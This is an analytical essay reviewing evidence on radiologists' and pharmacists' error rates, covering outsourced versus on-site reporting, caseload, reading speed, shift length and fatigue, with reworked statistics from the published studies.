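Among the surgical patients whose reports received an addendum, 60 first reports contained a major discrepancy. The second look resolved 45 of them, a catch rate of 75%. In eight of the other 15 cases, the second consultant agreed with the wrong report, and in seven, the consultant changed it to something else that was also wrong. The second look introduced a major discrepancy into only 2 of the 575 reports without one, a false alarm rate of 0.3%. The resulting d′ is about 3.4, compared with about 2.5 for the pharmacists who checked photographs of pills. Among the patients who had no open surgery, second looks resolved only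 19 of 35 major discrepancies (54%) and introduced three.

These rates may make the second readers look more accurate than they were, because the auditor who decided which report was right came from their hospital and may have shared their habits. The published method doesn't mention any rule against auditors judging their own reports.

A correct addendum can also come too late. In 14 of the 45 resolved surgical cases, the addendum wasn't available before the operation, although only one of those 14 patients came to harm. Departments were also less likely to review outsourced reports than trainees' reports. Of the 61 departments where trainees reported on call, at least 48 reviewed the trainees' scans the next morning or working day. Of the 38 departments that used off-site reporters, 22 didn't routinely review their reports, even though off-site reports had the highest rate of major discrepancies.

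### Why other studies find error rates below 1%

The best-known evidence in favour of outsourcing comes from the London hospital described above, where Joachim Hohmann and colleagues followed 1,028 patients scanned between December 2009 and April 2010. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study finds few errors from after-hours teleradiology service* reports that a panel of five hospital radiologists re-read the scans each morning without seeing the company's reports. The panel seriously disagreed with the company in 13 cases. After six months of follow-up, the company was found to be wrong in eight cases (0.8% of all patients) and the panel in two, with three still unclear.

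This 0.8% isn't directly comparable to the audit's 8.7%, because Hohmann defined serious errors much more narrowly, requiring a strong likelihood of at least moderate harm. The panel put another 40 disagreements in a category for errors of debatable importance or with a low likelihood of harm, and some of these would probably have counted as major in the audit. Adding all of them brings the total to 53 patients, or 5.2%, which is much closer to the audit's figure.

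The London scans were also a different mix, with more head scans than abdominal scans. No on-site radiologist wrote first reports on similar scans that night, so the study has no real comparison group. Hohmann and colleagues compared their result with published error rates of 1.6% to 24% for hospital staff, but the 24% came from 130 patients with multiple severe injuries. The study is good evidence that a well-supplied company can make few dangerous mistakes, but not that the hospital's own staff would have made as many.

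Companies' own figures are lower still. In 2016, Telemedicine Clinic had second radiologists re-read the scans behind 8,937 of its reports without seeing those reports. It recorded minor disagreements in 5%, moderate ones in under 2% and no major ones. At the audit's 3.1% rate for on-site consultants, that many reports would have had about 280 major discrepancies. The audit covered abdominal scans, which are harder than most, but zero is still hard to believe under its definition. The company presumably reserves "major" for graver errors, and may well class as "moderate" some that Howlett's auditors would have called major.

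The lowest figure, 0.15%, comes from a different way of finding errors. In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018) counted 4,294 major discrepancies among 2.9 million examinations in the 2015 database of an American teleradiology firm. The database doesn't need to be complete for their purpose, which was to study workload and shift length, but the 0.15% includes only major discrepancies that somebody found and the firm confirmed.

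CRICO's *Teleradiology Risks Elevated* explains that American teleradiologists often write a preliminary report overnight, and the hospital's own radiologists review the scan the next day. The firm, vRad, learns of possible errors from client hospitals, which submit them through a website, and from re-reading 2% of its own final reports. Its database therefore omits errors that hospitals correct without telling the firm. If the firm's readers had made major errors at the 3.1% rate of the audit's on-site consultants, about 91,000 of the examinations would have contained a major error, and the database would include only one in 21 of those examinations. That rate may be too high for the firm's mix of work, but the example shows how far a count that depends on submissions could fall short. vRad now advertises a similar figure as "99.87% accuracy", and the headline doesn't mention how few reports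 the firm re-reads itself.

### Omissions in Manchester

Obayi and colleagues compared 79 outsourced reports with 113 local ones on emergency abdominal scans at North Manchester General Hospital in 2023. They checked whether each report commented on each part of the abdomen. Outsourced reports mentioned the blood vessels in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for local reports, and the lymph nodes in 67%, compared with 83%. They concluded that outsourced reports "significantly underreported" important structures.

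A radiologist may look at a healthy spleen and leave it out of the report, so an unmentioned organ wasn't necessarily missed. Nobody re-read the Manchester scans, so the study can't show whether anything was wrong with the unmentioned organs. Its closest measure of detection is the count of incidental findings, which are things the doctor who ordered the scan wasn't looking for. These appeared in 20% of outsourced reports and 18% of local ones, which gives no sign that outsourced readers saw less.

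Report format explains only part of the difference. Some radiologists filled in a structured list of organs and others wrote free prose, and local radiologists used the list more often (29% of reports, against 13%). Every structured report mentioned the lymph nodes, so the figures for prose reports alone can be calculated. Local radiologists mentioned the lymph nodes in 61 of 80 prose reports (76%) and outsourced ones in 43 of 69 (62%). The less complete outsourced reports could reflect hurry, or a habit of answering only the question asked. When a report doesn't mention the lymph nodes, a surgeon can't tell whether the radiologist checked them.

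### Distance or missing context?

The German study by Storjohann and colleagues is the best test of distance, because the same 20 radiologists read both the in-house and the remote scans. Senior colleagues who proofread the reports made clinically important changes to 6.1% of the in-house reports (335 of 5,509) and 5.8% of the remote ones (98 of 1,700). With this many reports, the remote rate is unlikely to be more than about one percentage point higher than the in-house rate, which rules out a gap like the one in the British audit.

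The study is a much weaker test of whether missing context causes errors. The on-call radiologists lacked the smaller hospitals' earlier scans, and the seniors who proofread their reports probably did too. If an earlier scan would have exposed an error, both could have missed it, and the study would have counted the report as correct. Telemedicine Clinic's second readers similarly didn't know what surgeons later found. The British auditors could consult the images and records of the patient's own hospital, and they found many more errors in remote reports. That is what one would expect if missing context causes errors that only someone with the context can see.

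The German comparison also leaves out one benefit of working in the building. Storjohann and colleagues excluded reports that someone had edited before the next weekday, which were 3.9% of in-house reports and 1.2% of remote ones. They attribute the higher in-house rate to immediate feedback from clinicians. Some of those edits were presumably corrections that a remote reader had less chance to make.

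Radiologists who read from home for their own hospital are a useful comparison because they can be miles away but still have its archive, its notes and colleagues they know. RSNA's *International Perspectives on Remote Radiology* cites a 2021 American survey in which nearly 40% of radiologists reported working remotely. The review *Technical requirements and optimization strategies for home-based teleradiology workstations* concludes that a properly equipped home workstation allows the same diagnostic performance as a hospital reading room. Another review, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, cites a study in which specialists in children's brain imaging read more scans, and read them faster, with no loss of accuracy when they worked remotely. These findings are encouraging, but the job depends on more than equipment, and results from one group of specialists may not apply to everyone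 who reads from home. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Homeworking for radiologists* (2023), welcomes the uninterrupted time that home reporting allows but still wants enough radiologists on site to advise clinical colleagues and trainees.

A radiologist's specialty can matter more for other scans than it seems to have done in the abdominal audit. In *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic*, by Dixon, Dattani and colleagues (2026), a chest specialist re-read 243 chest scans from one week at a hospital in Bath, blind to the original reports, to find errors in the reporting of lung nodules, small growths that are mostly harmless but sometimes cancerous. Chest specialists had made no errors in 46 reports, the hospital's general radiologists 7 in 80 (9%), and outsourced radiologists 17 in 116 (15%). Chance could easily produce the difference between the last two groups. Only 4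 of the 24 errors were missed nodules, and the rest were wrong or absent advice on what to do next. The specialists may have done better partly because another chest specialist judged them, but a hospital that sends chest scans to a distant generalist is changing the reader's specialty as well as their location. Similarly, *On-call or not on-call, what difference does it make in paediatric radiology?* reports that paediatric radiologists who reviewed 464 on-call examinations of children found more misdiagnoses by general radiologists than by trainees.

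American malpractice claims also suggest that communication is a weak point. *Teleradiology and malpractice* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2026) discusses an analysis in which communication failures featured in 25.9% of teleradiology claims and 12.6% of other claims. Alhasan and colleagues blame poor communication systems rather than distance, though Alhasan works for a teleradiology company. They also point out that the analysis didn't match the two groups of cases, and that teleradiologists handle many of the most urgent ones. Claims can't provide an error rate because they don't include scans that nobody sued over. A correct report that reaches the surgeon too late harms the patient much as a missed finding does, but none of the studies that compare reports would count it.

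The evidence therefore favours missing context over physical distance, but specialty, tiredness and workload remain possible causes of the audit's result. One small study fits neither explanation well. Redman and colleagues compared radiologists' reports with what surgeons found in 71 emergency abdominal cases at Ealing Hospital in London, where in-house consultants read scans by day and the company Medica read them at night. They give major discrepancy rates of 5.6% for Medica and 9.9% for the in-house radiologists, but they wrongly divide both counts by all 71 scans. Divided by the scans each group read, the rates are 10% (4 of 40) and 23% (7 of 31). The difference isn't statistically significant, and the sample leaves out patients who never had an operation because a report missed something. Still, Medica's radiologists did no worse than the in-house consultants, despite working remotely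 and at night.

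## Do faster work and larger caseloads mean more missed errors?

Verifiers miss errors when they are rushed into spending too little time on each item, and a small experiment suggests that halving radiologists' reading time is enough to cause this. The effect of a large caseload is less clear when people set their own pace. In the largest study, shifts with serious errors were much busier than the average shift, but this would have happened even if every scan had carried the same risk, because a shift with more scans has more chances for error. Some studies that count errors per scan instead of per shift suggest that busy shifts are somewhat riskier, but none of them fully separates the effect of caseload from other differences between busy and quiet days.

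### Reading at double speed

In a 2015 experiment, five senior radiologists each reported on 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their usual speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. The researchers based both speeds on each radiologist's own average reporting time. The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27%) at double speed.

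The researchers set the pace, so radiologists slowing down for hard cases can't explain the results. But only five radiologists took part. The published P value of 0.032 treats the 60 reports at each speed as independent, although each radiologist wrote 12 of them. Four of the five did worse at double speed and one did better. If speed made no difference, four or more would do worse about 19% of the time by chance. Hurrying quite plausibly did harm, but we can't tell how much, because even if the 60 reports are treated as independent, the results fit anything from 1.1 to about 6 times as many misses.

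The 10% and 27% are also shares of reports, not of abnormalities, so the catch rate depends on how many important abnormalities the scans contained. If the 60 scans at each speed contained 60, the catch rate fell from 90% to 73%. If they contained 40, it fell from 85% to 60%.

A lower catch rate can still mean more catches per hour. Suppose each scan shows one abnormality. In the time it takes to read 60 scans properly and find 54 abnormalities, the hurried radiologists would read 120 scans and find 88. That is worthwhile if nobody would otherwise read the second 60, although 32 patients would be wrongly told that nothing was the matter. If somebody is going to read all the scans anyway, hurrying only saves the hospital time, and more diagnoses are missed.

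*Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task* (Reilley, Grasha and Schafer, 2002) reports a larger experiment, in which 102 trained volunteers of college age did a pharmacist's task, checking simulated prescriptions for errors for two hours. One group checked 72 prescriptions, or one every 100 seconds, and the other checked 120, or one every 60 seconds. The group with the higher workload was only modestly worse at detecting errors, but the share its members caught varied a lot, and they had trouble spotting data-entry mistakes. They didn't report a significantly heavier workload or a worse mood than the other group. So asking verifiers whether they feel rushed may not reveal that they are missing more errors.

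### How much time does a check need?

Doubling the speed greatly worsened performance in one experiment, while cutting the time by 40% had little effect in the other. The very different tasks and people could explain this, but the same results would also be expected if extra time helps a lot up to a point and very little after that.

To find that point, researchers who study crowdsourcing (small online tasks done for pay) give workers tasks with known answers under several time limits, such as 0.2, 2 and 20 seconds, in random order. When the time runs out, the screen stops accepting answers. The researchers then plot the share of wrong or unfinished answers against the time allowed, called an error-time curve. In one of their tasks, workers failed 95% of the time with one second and 10% of the time with about two and a half.

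Almost everyone fails when the time is very short, but as workers get more time, the error rate usually falls steeply and then levels off. The damage from hurrying therefore depends on how much time workers were taking before. One of the crowdsourcing tasks, finding a spelling mistake in a sentence, is fairly close to a verifier's job. Workers with no time limit took 10.9 seconds over it, but they needed only 5.5 seconds to get their error rate down to about 10%. An employer could have doubled their speed and kept errors near that level, but doubling it again would probably have pushed workers into the range where errors rise steeply.

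Working faster also affects some errors more than others. In experiments with chest X-rays, radiologists noticed obvious cancers almost every time, even when they saw the image for only a quarter of a second, but they sometimes missed subtle cancers even with unlimited time. Overall they missed more cancers with a second or less than with four seconds, and in some experiments four seconds was as good as no limit. So when a queue speeds up, verifiers will probably keep catching the obvious errors but miss more of the ones that take a bit of looking. If a test of verifiers uses obvious seeded errors, it will make speed look harmless even when verifiers are missing more of the subtle ones.

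Nobody seems to have measured such a curve for the jobs described earlier, so we can't tell whether a pharmacist's 0.8 seconds per bottle photograph or a moderator's 15 to 20 seconds per post is plenty or far too little.

Lawyers have tried to prove carelessness from reading times. In a 2020 malpractice case, a radiologist had missed bleeding around the brain after spending 6 minutes and 27 seconds on a CT scan of the head and neck, or about half a second per image. That pace isn't far from normal. An American radiologist in private practice has to read roughly 34 abdominal scans a day to reach a typical output, and a CT examination averaged 679 images in 2010. A seven-hour day with 90 minutes for telephone calls and breaks leaves 0.86 seconds per image. Radiologists scroll through the images in a continuous sequence, so the average time per image is a poor measure of how well they looked.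 Looking for longer can also create false alarms. In a study of trainees searching an image, their late observations were more often wrong than right.

### The trap in 2.9 million examinations

Experiments are small and artificial, but errors can also be studied in the records of ordinary working days. The largest such study, *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* by Hanna and colleagues, analyzed 2.9 million teleradiology examinations from vRad. Radiologists read an average of 67.6 examinations per shift (standard deviation 60.2), but 119.0 in shifts with at least one major discrepancy. Hanna and colleagues concluded that higher volumes are associated with more major discrepancies.

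A shift with more scans is more likely to contain an error because there are more chances to make one. This doesn't mean that a radiologist on a busy shift is more likely to get any given scan wrong.

Shifts with errors can be busier than average even if workload doesn't affect accuracy, because radiologists read more scans on busy shifts and so make more errors. For example, a firm might have 100 quiet shifts of 20 scans each and 100 busy shifts of 100 scans each, with radiologists getting one scan in every 1,000 wrong on both. There would then be 2 errors on the quiet shifts and 10 on the busy ones. The average shift has 60 scans, but the average shift with an error has (2 × 20 + 10 × 100) / 12, or about 87.

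The same reasoning works for any mixture of shifts. Let n be the number of examinations in a shift, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let each examination have the same small chance p of a major error. A shift then has a chance of about pn of containing an error, so a shift with twice as many examinations is twice as likely to end up in the error group. The average volume in that group is an average weighted by n:

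mean volume of shifts with an error = (mean of n²) / (mean of n) = (μ² + σ²) / μ = μ + σ²/μ

With the teleradiology firm's numbers, this gives 67.6 + 60.2²/67.6, or about 121, compared with the observed 119. The formula gives a slightly high prediction because it counts a shift with two errors twice. If we count each shift once and assume that volumes follow a gamma distribution, a common type of skewed distribution, the prediction is about 117. Either way, the observed difference is close to what we would expect if busy shifts had no effect on the risk per scan.

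This result is evidence against a very steep effect. If the risk per examination had risen in proportion to the volume, the same assumptions would put the average at around 175 examinations. But the result doesn't prove that busy shifts are safe. The radiologists who read the most may have been the quickest and best, or they may have had more plain X-rays, which take less time than CT scans and are probably less risky. Either could hide harm caused by the workload.

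The firm's figures for reading speed have the same problem. Radiologists read an average of 13 examinations an hour in shifts with errors and 11 in shifts without. Faster shifts also tend to contain more scans, and so more chances for an error. If speed were unrelated to shift length, equal risk per scan would have produced an average of about 15 an hour in shifts with errors, a larger difference than the one observed. The figures therefore don't show that reading about 16% more slowly would prevent errors, as some have taken them to suggest.

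### Do errors pile up at the end of a shift?

Hanna and colleagues also found that errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into the shift. At first sight, this finding doesn't share the weakness of the volume result. Only long shifts have an eleventh hour, so radiologists should read fewer scans in total during that hour than during the first. If every scan carried the same risk, there should be fewer errors late in the shift, unless more scans tended to arrive then.

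The peak is almost too large to believe. The median error came 10 hours into the shift. Even if every shift lasted 12 hours and scans arrived at a steady rate, the risk per scan would have to be five times as high in the last two hours as before for half of the errors to fall in those two hours. The average shift was probably much shorter, since 67.6 examinations at 11 an hour take about six hours, and shorter shifts would require a far larger increase in risk.

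These hours may be the lengths of the shifts in which errors occurred, rather than the times when the errors occurred. The median is 10 hours and the middle half of the values span only two hours, which looks more like a staff schedule than like mistakes scattered through a day. If so, the peak has the same weakness as the volume result, because long shifts contain more scans. Dividing the errors made in each hour by the scans read in that hour would settle the question.

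A smaller study, *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, covers 8,062 reports that trainees wrote during 12-hour night shifts in the first half of 2010. Senior radiologists reviewed every report and found 79 major discrepancies. The last two hours accounted for 29% of the discrepancies but only 15% of the other reports, which means that about 1.9% of reports from those hours had a major discrepancy, compared with 0.8% from earlier in the shift. The rate was flat or slightly lower in the middle of the shift and then roughly doubled at the end.

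The number of examinations in the shift, however, made no visible difference. Reports with discrepancies were compared with reports without them. Both kinds are more likely to come from busy shifts, so the comparison doesn't make those shifts seem more error-prone just because they produce more reports. The estimated increase in the odds of an error was zero for each additional examination, with a confidence interval that reached 1%. An increase of 1% per examination would compound to 28% over 25 examinations, so a moderate effect remains possible.

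The last two hours of a night shift fall in the early morning, when the body clock makes people sleepy, so even here we can't tell whether the number of hours worked was to blame. In *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate*, Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon (2011) reported that major discrepancies in trainees' readings of CT scans fell from 2.2% to 1.1% after night shifts were cut from 12 hours to 10, which they attributed to reduced fatigue. That is a surprisingly large fall, because leaving out the last two hours would have lowered the overall rate among the 8,062 reports above by only about a sixth. The shorter nights may have left the trainees better rested throughout their shifts, but something else may also have changed between the two periods.

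### Errors per shift in a Houston pharmacy

The same problem is more obvious in a study of pharmacists at a large medical centre in Houston. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015) reports that 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 medication orders, and that the hospital's voluntary reporting system recorded 92 of their errors. The published rates are errors per 100 shifts, and they rise steeply with the number of orders verified per shift. Dividing the errors by the number of orders in each band gives a very different pattern.

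| Orders verified in the shift | Errors per 100 shifts | Implied errors per 100,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 | 13–26 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 | 21–42 |
| More than 400 | 11.11 | less than 28 |

The busiest shifts had more than four times as many errors as the quietest, but they also had at least two to four times as many orders. The ranges in the last column overlap, so the risk per order may have risen, stayed level or fallen.

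The study's error rates by band also seem inconsistent with its overall rate. The overall rate is 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders (92 errors in 1,887,751 orders), but the figures for the two lower bands imply at least 13 per 100,000. At about 300 orders per shift, verifying all the orders would take about 6,300 shifts. That works out to 1.5 errors per 100 shifts, which is lower than the rate in any band.

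The original thesis, Gorbach's *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (2013), suggests a likely explanation for the discrepancy. It defines workload as the average number of orders verified per pharmacist per shift, so a "shift" may be a shift of the whole department. Three shifts a day from July 2011 to June 2012 makes 1,098, and 92 errors over that many shifts is 8.4 per 100, well within the published range. If so, the implied rates in the table are wrong, because a department's shift includes several pharmacists' orders. The error count would then depend on how many pharmacists were on duty as well as on how busy each of them was, and the bands would be an even weaker guide to the risk per order.

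Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that the study showed "how remarkably safe" order verification was overall. But the rate of 4.87 per 100,000 orders comes from voluntary reports and is a share of all orders, so it doesn't measure what share of errors verification caught.

Figures from two hospitals in Taiwan allow a better comparison because they are per prescription. Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, counted how often pharmacists queried a prescription or suggested a change. For each additional prescription a pharmacist handled per day, suggestions per prescription fell by about 3% in 2012–2015 and 2% in 2016–2018. In the earlier period, they fell by 4% even for problems the software had already flagged. Busy pharmacists may have been clicking past the warnings, or they may have acted on them without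 filing a report.

Inconsistent reporting seems to be a serious problem with the dispensing error figures. In 2012–2015, busier months had fewer recorded dispensing errors per prescription, and in 2016–2018 they had slightly more. Heavy work is unlikely to have made pharmacists more careful until 2015 and less careful afterwards. The two hospitals used the same reporting system, but one recorded 13 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other only 1, probably more because of differences in the staff's willingness to report than in their accuracy. Suggestions may be a better measure, since the hospitals paid pharmacists up to 100 Taiwan dollars (about three US dollars) for each one. But the daily workload fell while the hospitals improved their software, and both changes could have increased the number of suggestions.

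### Counting errors per examination

The most useful evidence on caseload comes from an American academic hospital where 16 neuroradiologists read scans of the brain, spine, head and neck. When one of them is on clinical duty, a computer picks three finished examinations at random for that person to re-check. The hospital also reviews reports that someone has amended. Three studies have used the resulting database, and their results depend heavily on the method of counting.

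*Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues, 2023) found that shifts with an error averaged 46.6 examinations, while shifts without one averaged 34.1. As in the teleradiology study, this comparison is misleading because shifts with more examinations have more chances for an error. With a standard deviation of 18.6, equal risk per examination would give the shifts with errors an average of about 44, which accounts for most of the gap. The remaining difference of two or three examinations is small but probably not due to chance.

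A year later, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, divided the errors by the number of examinations. The hospital found 1.59 errors per 1,000 examinations in shifts of up to 26 examinations and 2.58 in larger shifts. A finer split gave 1.59 for shifts of up to 24 examinations, 2.44 for 25 to 66, and 3.03 for 67 to 90. Above 90 the rate dropped to 2.07, but there were too few such shifts to conclude much from the drop. These results show a higher risk per examination on busy shifts, which neither the teleradiology study nor the Houston study could show.

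The threshold of 26 is less reliable than the general rise in risk. Ivanovic and colleagues tried every possible cut-off and kept the one that separated the groups most sharply. This method tends to exaggerate the difference, and it will produce a cut-off even if the risk rises smoothly. When they allowed two cut-offs, the best ones were at 19 and 28. They recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift, but many other limits would fit their data nearly as well.

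Two of their percentages are also wrong. They write that the error rate in shifts of 67 to 90 examinations was "226% higher" than in shifts of up to 19. The rates are 3.03 and 1.34, so the first is 226% of the second, or 126% higher. They also say that a limit of 19 could reduce errors by 57%, but going from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 is a reduction of 43%.

The hospital found only a fraction of the errors. The 2024 paper cites studies that put major errors at 20 to 60 per 1,000 radiology reports, compared with the 2.36 per 1,000 found here. This wouldn't bias the comparison if the hospital found the same fraction of errors from busy and quiet shifts, which the random re-checks make fairly plausible. A more serious problem is that the analysis didn't adjust for other differences between shifts. Evening shifts lasted 6 hours and weekend shifts 9 to 12, so the same number of examinations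 meant a faster pace in the evening. Busy shifts may also have included a larger share of simple scans, in which case the true effect of caseload would be larger than it appears.

The third study handles some of this by matching. For 564 examinations with errors, the researchers picked 1,019 without errors that the same radiologists had read and that were of the same type. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*, the examinations with errors came from shifts with an average volume of 50, and the others from shifts with an average of 45.4. (The article gives both figures in minutes, but they are numbers of examinations.)

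Examinations without errors came from shifts averaging 45.4 examinations, compared with 34 for a typical error-free shift. The first figure is higher because busy shifts contain most of the examinations, so an examination picked at random probably comes from one. The fair comparison is therefore between 50 for examinations with errors and 45.4 for those without, a difference of about 10%. This supports a real effect of caseload, but a much smaller one than the comparison between shifts suggested.

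Caseload also seems to affect some mistakes more than others. Radiologists distinguish perceptual errors, where the reader doesn't see the abnormality, from interpretive ones, where the reader sees it but misjudges it. Perceptual errors made up 84% of the errors in the 2023 study of shifts, and they came from busier shifts than interpretive errors did (49.5 examinations against 43.3). *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, which used another collection of known errors, has a similar result for speed. Its abstract gives a pace of 6.0 cases an hour for perceptual errors and 5.0 for interpretive ones. All of these readings contained an error, so a general tendency for errors to happen on busier shifts can't explain the difference. The type of scan may explain part of it, because interpretive errors were more common on MRI scans, which may take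 longer to read.

### Why slow readings can contain more errors

The matched study also found that radiologists had spent longer on the examinations with errors, an average of 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8 minutes on the others. This seems to contradict the double-speed experiment.

The most likely reason is that hard scans take longer and are also easier to get wrong. Matching by examination type doesn't remove this problem, since one brain scan may be normal and the next may show three diseases. The measure of time is also crude. Medical Xpress' *Diagnostic errors in neuroradiology* (2023) explains that the researchers counted the minutes since the radiologist had finished the previous report, which would include phone calls and coffee breaks. An interruption could both lengthen the reading and cause the error. The finding therefore doesn't show that radiologists would make fewer errors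 by reading faster. Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, reverses cause and effect, presenting the errors as the cause of the long readings and large caseloads.

Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes an analysis by the radiologists Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin, who found no credible evidence that fast readers are less accurate than slow ones. Some radiologists are fast because they are reading the type of scan they trained for. This is a good reason not to judge radiologists by their speed. But Muroff and Berlin also conclude that speed doesn't influence accuracy at all, which doesn't follow, because any radiologist, fast or slow, could still make more errors when pushed to read faster than they can manage.

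A study at Logan Hospital in Queensland, Australia, also appears reassuring. Radiographers there, the staff who take X-rays, write a quick opinion on whether an image shows something like a fracture. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) compared 1,152 of these opinions with the radiologists' reports and found no significant link between hourly workload and accuracy. Its accuracy score also counts cases where the radiographer gave no opinion, but we can calculate a catch rate from the published numbers. The radiographers caught 75% of the abnormalities at night, 76% during the day and 74% in the evening, even though the hourly number of examinations rose by nearly half from night to day and again from day to evening.

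The hospital added staff at busier times, typically having one radiographer on duty at night, two during the day and three in the evening. Individual radiographers therefore didn't get busier when the department did, and if anything the work per person was heaviest at night. The study shows that the catch rate held up with this staffing, but it gives little evidence about what would have happened without the extra staff. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* has a similar limitation. Its emergency radiologists wrote 20 reports an hour at night and 26 during the day, and seniors corrected slightly fewer of the night reports. But the difference wasn't significant, and the night staff also had long rest periods before and after their shifts.

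### Does any of this justify a fixed limit?

A 2022 review of the radiology evidence concluded that faster work and larger caseloads don't mean more missed errors, though the reviewers think accuracy almost certainly suffers once workloads, speeds and shifts go past some point. Nobody knows where that point is, and it probably differs between radiologists and between types of scan. The reviewers argue that an arbitrary limit could do more harm than no limit. Limiting the number of scans read per day would make some patients wait longer, and limiting reading speed would make radiologists work longer hours.

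They cite the American limit of 80 working hours a week for trainee doctors as a cautionary tale. Bertrand Bell, who chaired the commission behind the original New York rule, later said he had developed it "on my porch". A meta-analysis found that such restrictions did not uniformly improve patient safety.

The reviewers are right that no study supports a particular limit, as the weaknesses of the Houston and neuroradiology thresholds show. But their argument counts equally against leaving things as they are. A hospital without a limit still has a caseload, usually set by its budget and the number of scans that arrive, and nobody has shown that this caseload is safe either. The same is true of moderators' daily quotas and legal caps on pharmacists' prescriptions.

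An employer could test whether faster work means more missed errors by seeding errors in the queue and varying the pace. The employer would need about 200 seeded errors at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. A moderator who handles 1,500 posts a day would see that many in a week if 2% of the posts were seeded. A radiologist who gets one seeded scan a day would need most of a working year for each speed, so a hospital would have to pool the results of many radiologists. It would then know the average effect of hurrying, but not which radiologists could safely go faster.

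## What do fatigue and long runs of sound items do to a verifier?

People use "fatigue" for three things that can make a verifier miss errors. Tiredness builds up over a long day or a night without sleep. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events, and it can start within half an hour even after a good night's sleep. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Expecting nearly everything in the queue to be fine is enough to cause it, even in a rested verifier.

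Night work seems to make radiologists worse at reading scans, while an ordinary day's work has little effect. The vigilance decrement, a decline in detection as a task goes on, is easy to produce in a laboratory but mostly small or absent among professionals who set their own pace. For a verifier who sees 99% sound items, the largest of the three problems is probably the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss errors more often when they are rare, and breaks don't eliminate it.

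### After a long day or a sleepless night

The largest comparison of day and night work covers 5.9 million scans from an American teleradiology company. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, counted major discrepancies between the company's preliminary reports and its client hospitals' final reports. For advanced examinations, the rate was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For common ones, it was 0.13% by day and in the evening, and 0.14% overnight.

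Zhou and colleagues also report that the daytime risk for common examinations is 0.57 times the overnight risk, although the ratio of the raw rates is about 0.93. Only a very large adjustment for other differences between day and night could produce that gap. Their ratio for advanced examinations, 0.66, is easier to trust because it matches the raw rates. But patients who need an advanced scan at 3 a.m. may well be sicker than those scanned at noon, and their scans harder to read. Rates this low presumably leave out most errors, as vRad's figures do.

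Experiments avoid the first problem by giving tired and rested readers the same scans. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews several. In one, Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures in 60 cases, before and after a day of ordinary clinical work. They measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal scan more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The area fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after.

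This measure doesn't depend on where readers put their decision threshold, and we can convert it into d′ if the two bell curves have equal spread:

d′ = √2 × z(area)

Readers' d′ fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. A reader who kept the false alarm rate at 16% would have caught 76% of the fractures in the morning and 68% in the evening.

Krupinski's other experiments suggest that even this may overstate how much a normal day's work lowers accuracy. When 44 readers looked for nodules in chest CT scans, the trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75%, but the senior radiologists' accuracy didn't fall. In a third experiment, 20 radiologists who had just worked eight hours detected major fractures as well as 20 matched colleagues who had not.

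A night shift seems to do much more harm. Hanna and colleagues tested 12 radiologists and trainees on bone X-rays, once during a normal day and once the morning after an overnight shift, and their accuracy fell from 0.926 to 0.806. If these figures are also ROC areas, d′ fell from 2.0 to 1.2, and a reader with a 16% false alarm rate would catch 59% of the abnormalities instead of 85%. The size of this fall is very uncertain because the study had only 12 readers, but the fall is consistent with the doubling of trainees' errors in the last two hours of a 12-hour night.

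The readers in these experiments usually reported more fatigue on questionnaires in the late session, but none of Krupinski's experiments directly compared these scores with accuracy. A hospital therefore has little reason to think that asking readers whether they are tired would identify those who are missing things.

### Why radar operators stopped seeing submarines

Research on vigilance began with British radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45 (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). Norman Mackworth reproduced this decline in the laboratory by having airmen watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended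 limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

Psychologists have two main explanations for why detection falls as a watch goes on. According to the overload account, paying attention uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can replace it, so detection should fall faster when there is more to look at. According to the underload account, the task is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so the mind drifts and the person misses signals that appear during a lapse. Workload should then have the opposite effect, with detection suffering most when almost nothing is happening.

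Mackworth's task differs from most verification because the signal lasted only a moment, so an airman who drifted off for a few seconds could miss it completely. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, the image stays up until the expert moves on. Similarly, a pharmacist who daydreams over a drug order loses a few seconds but can still check the order. Watching live video is more like the radar operator's job.

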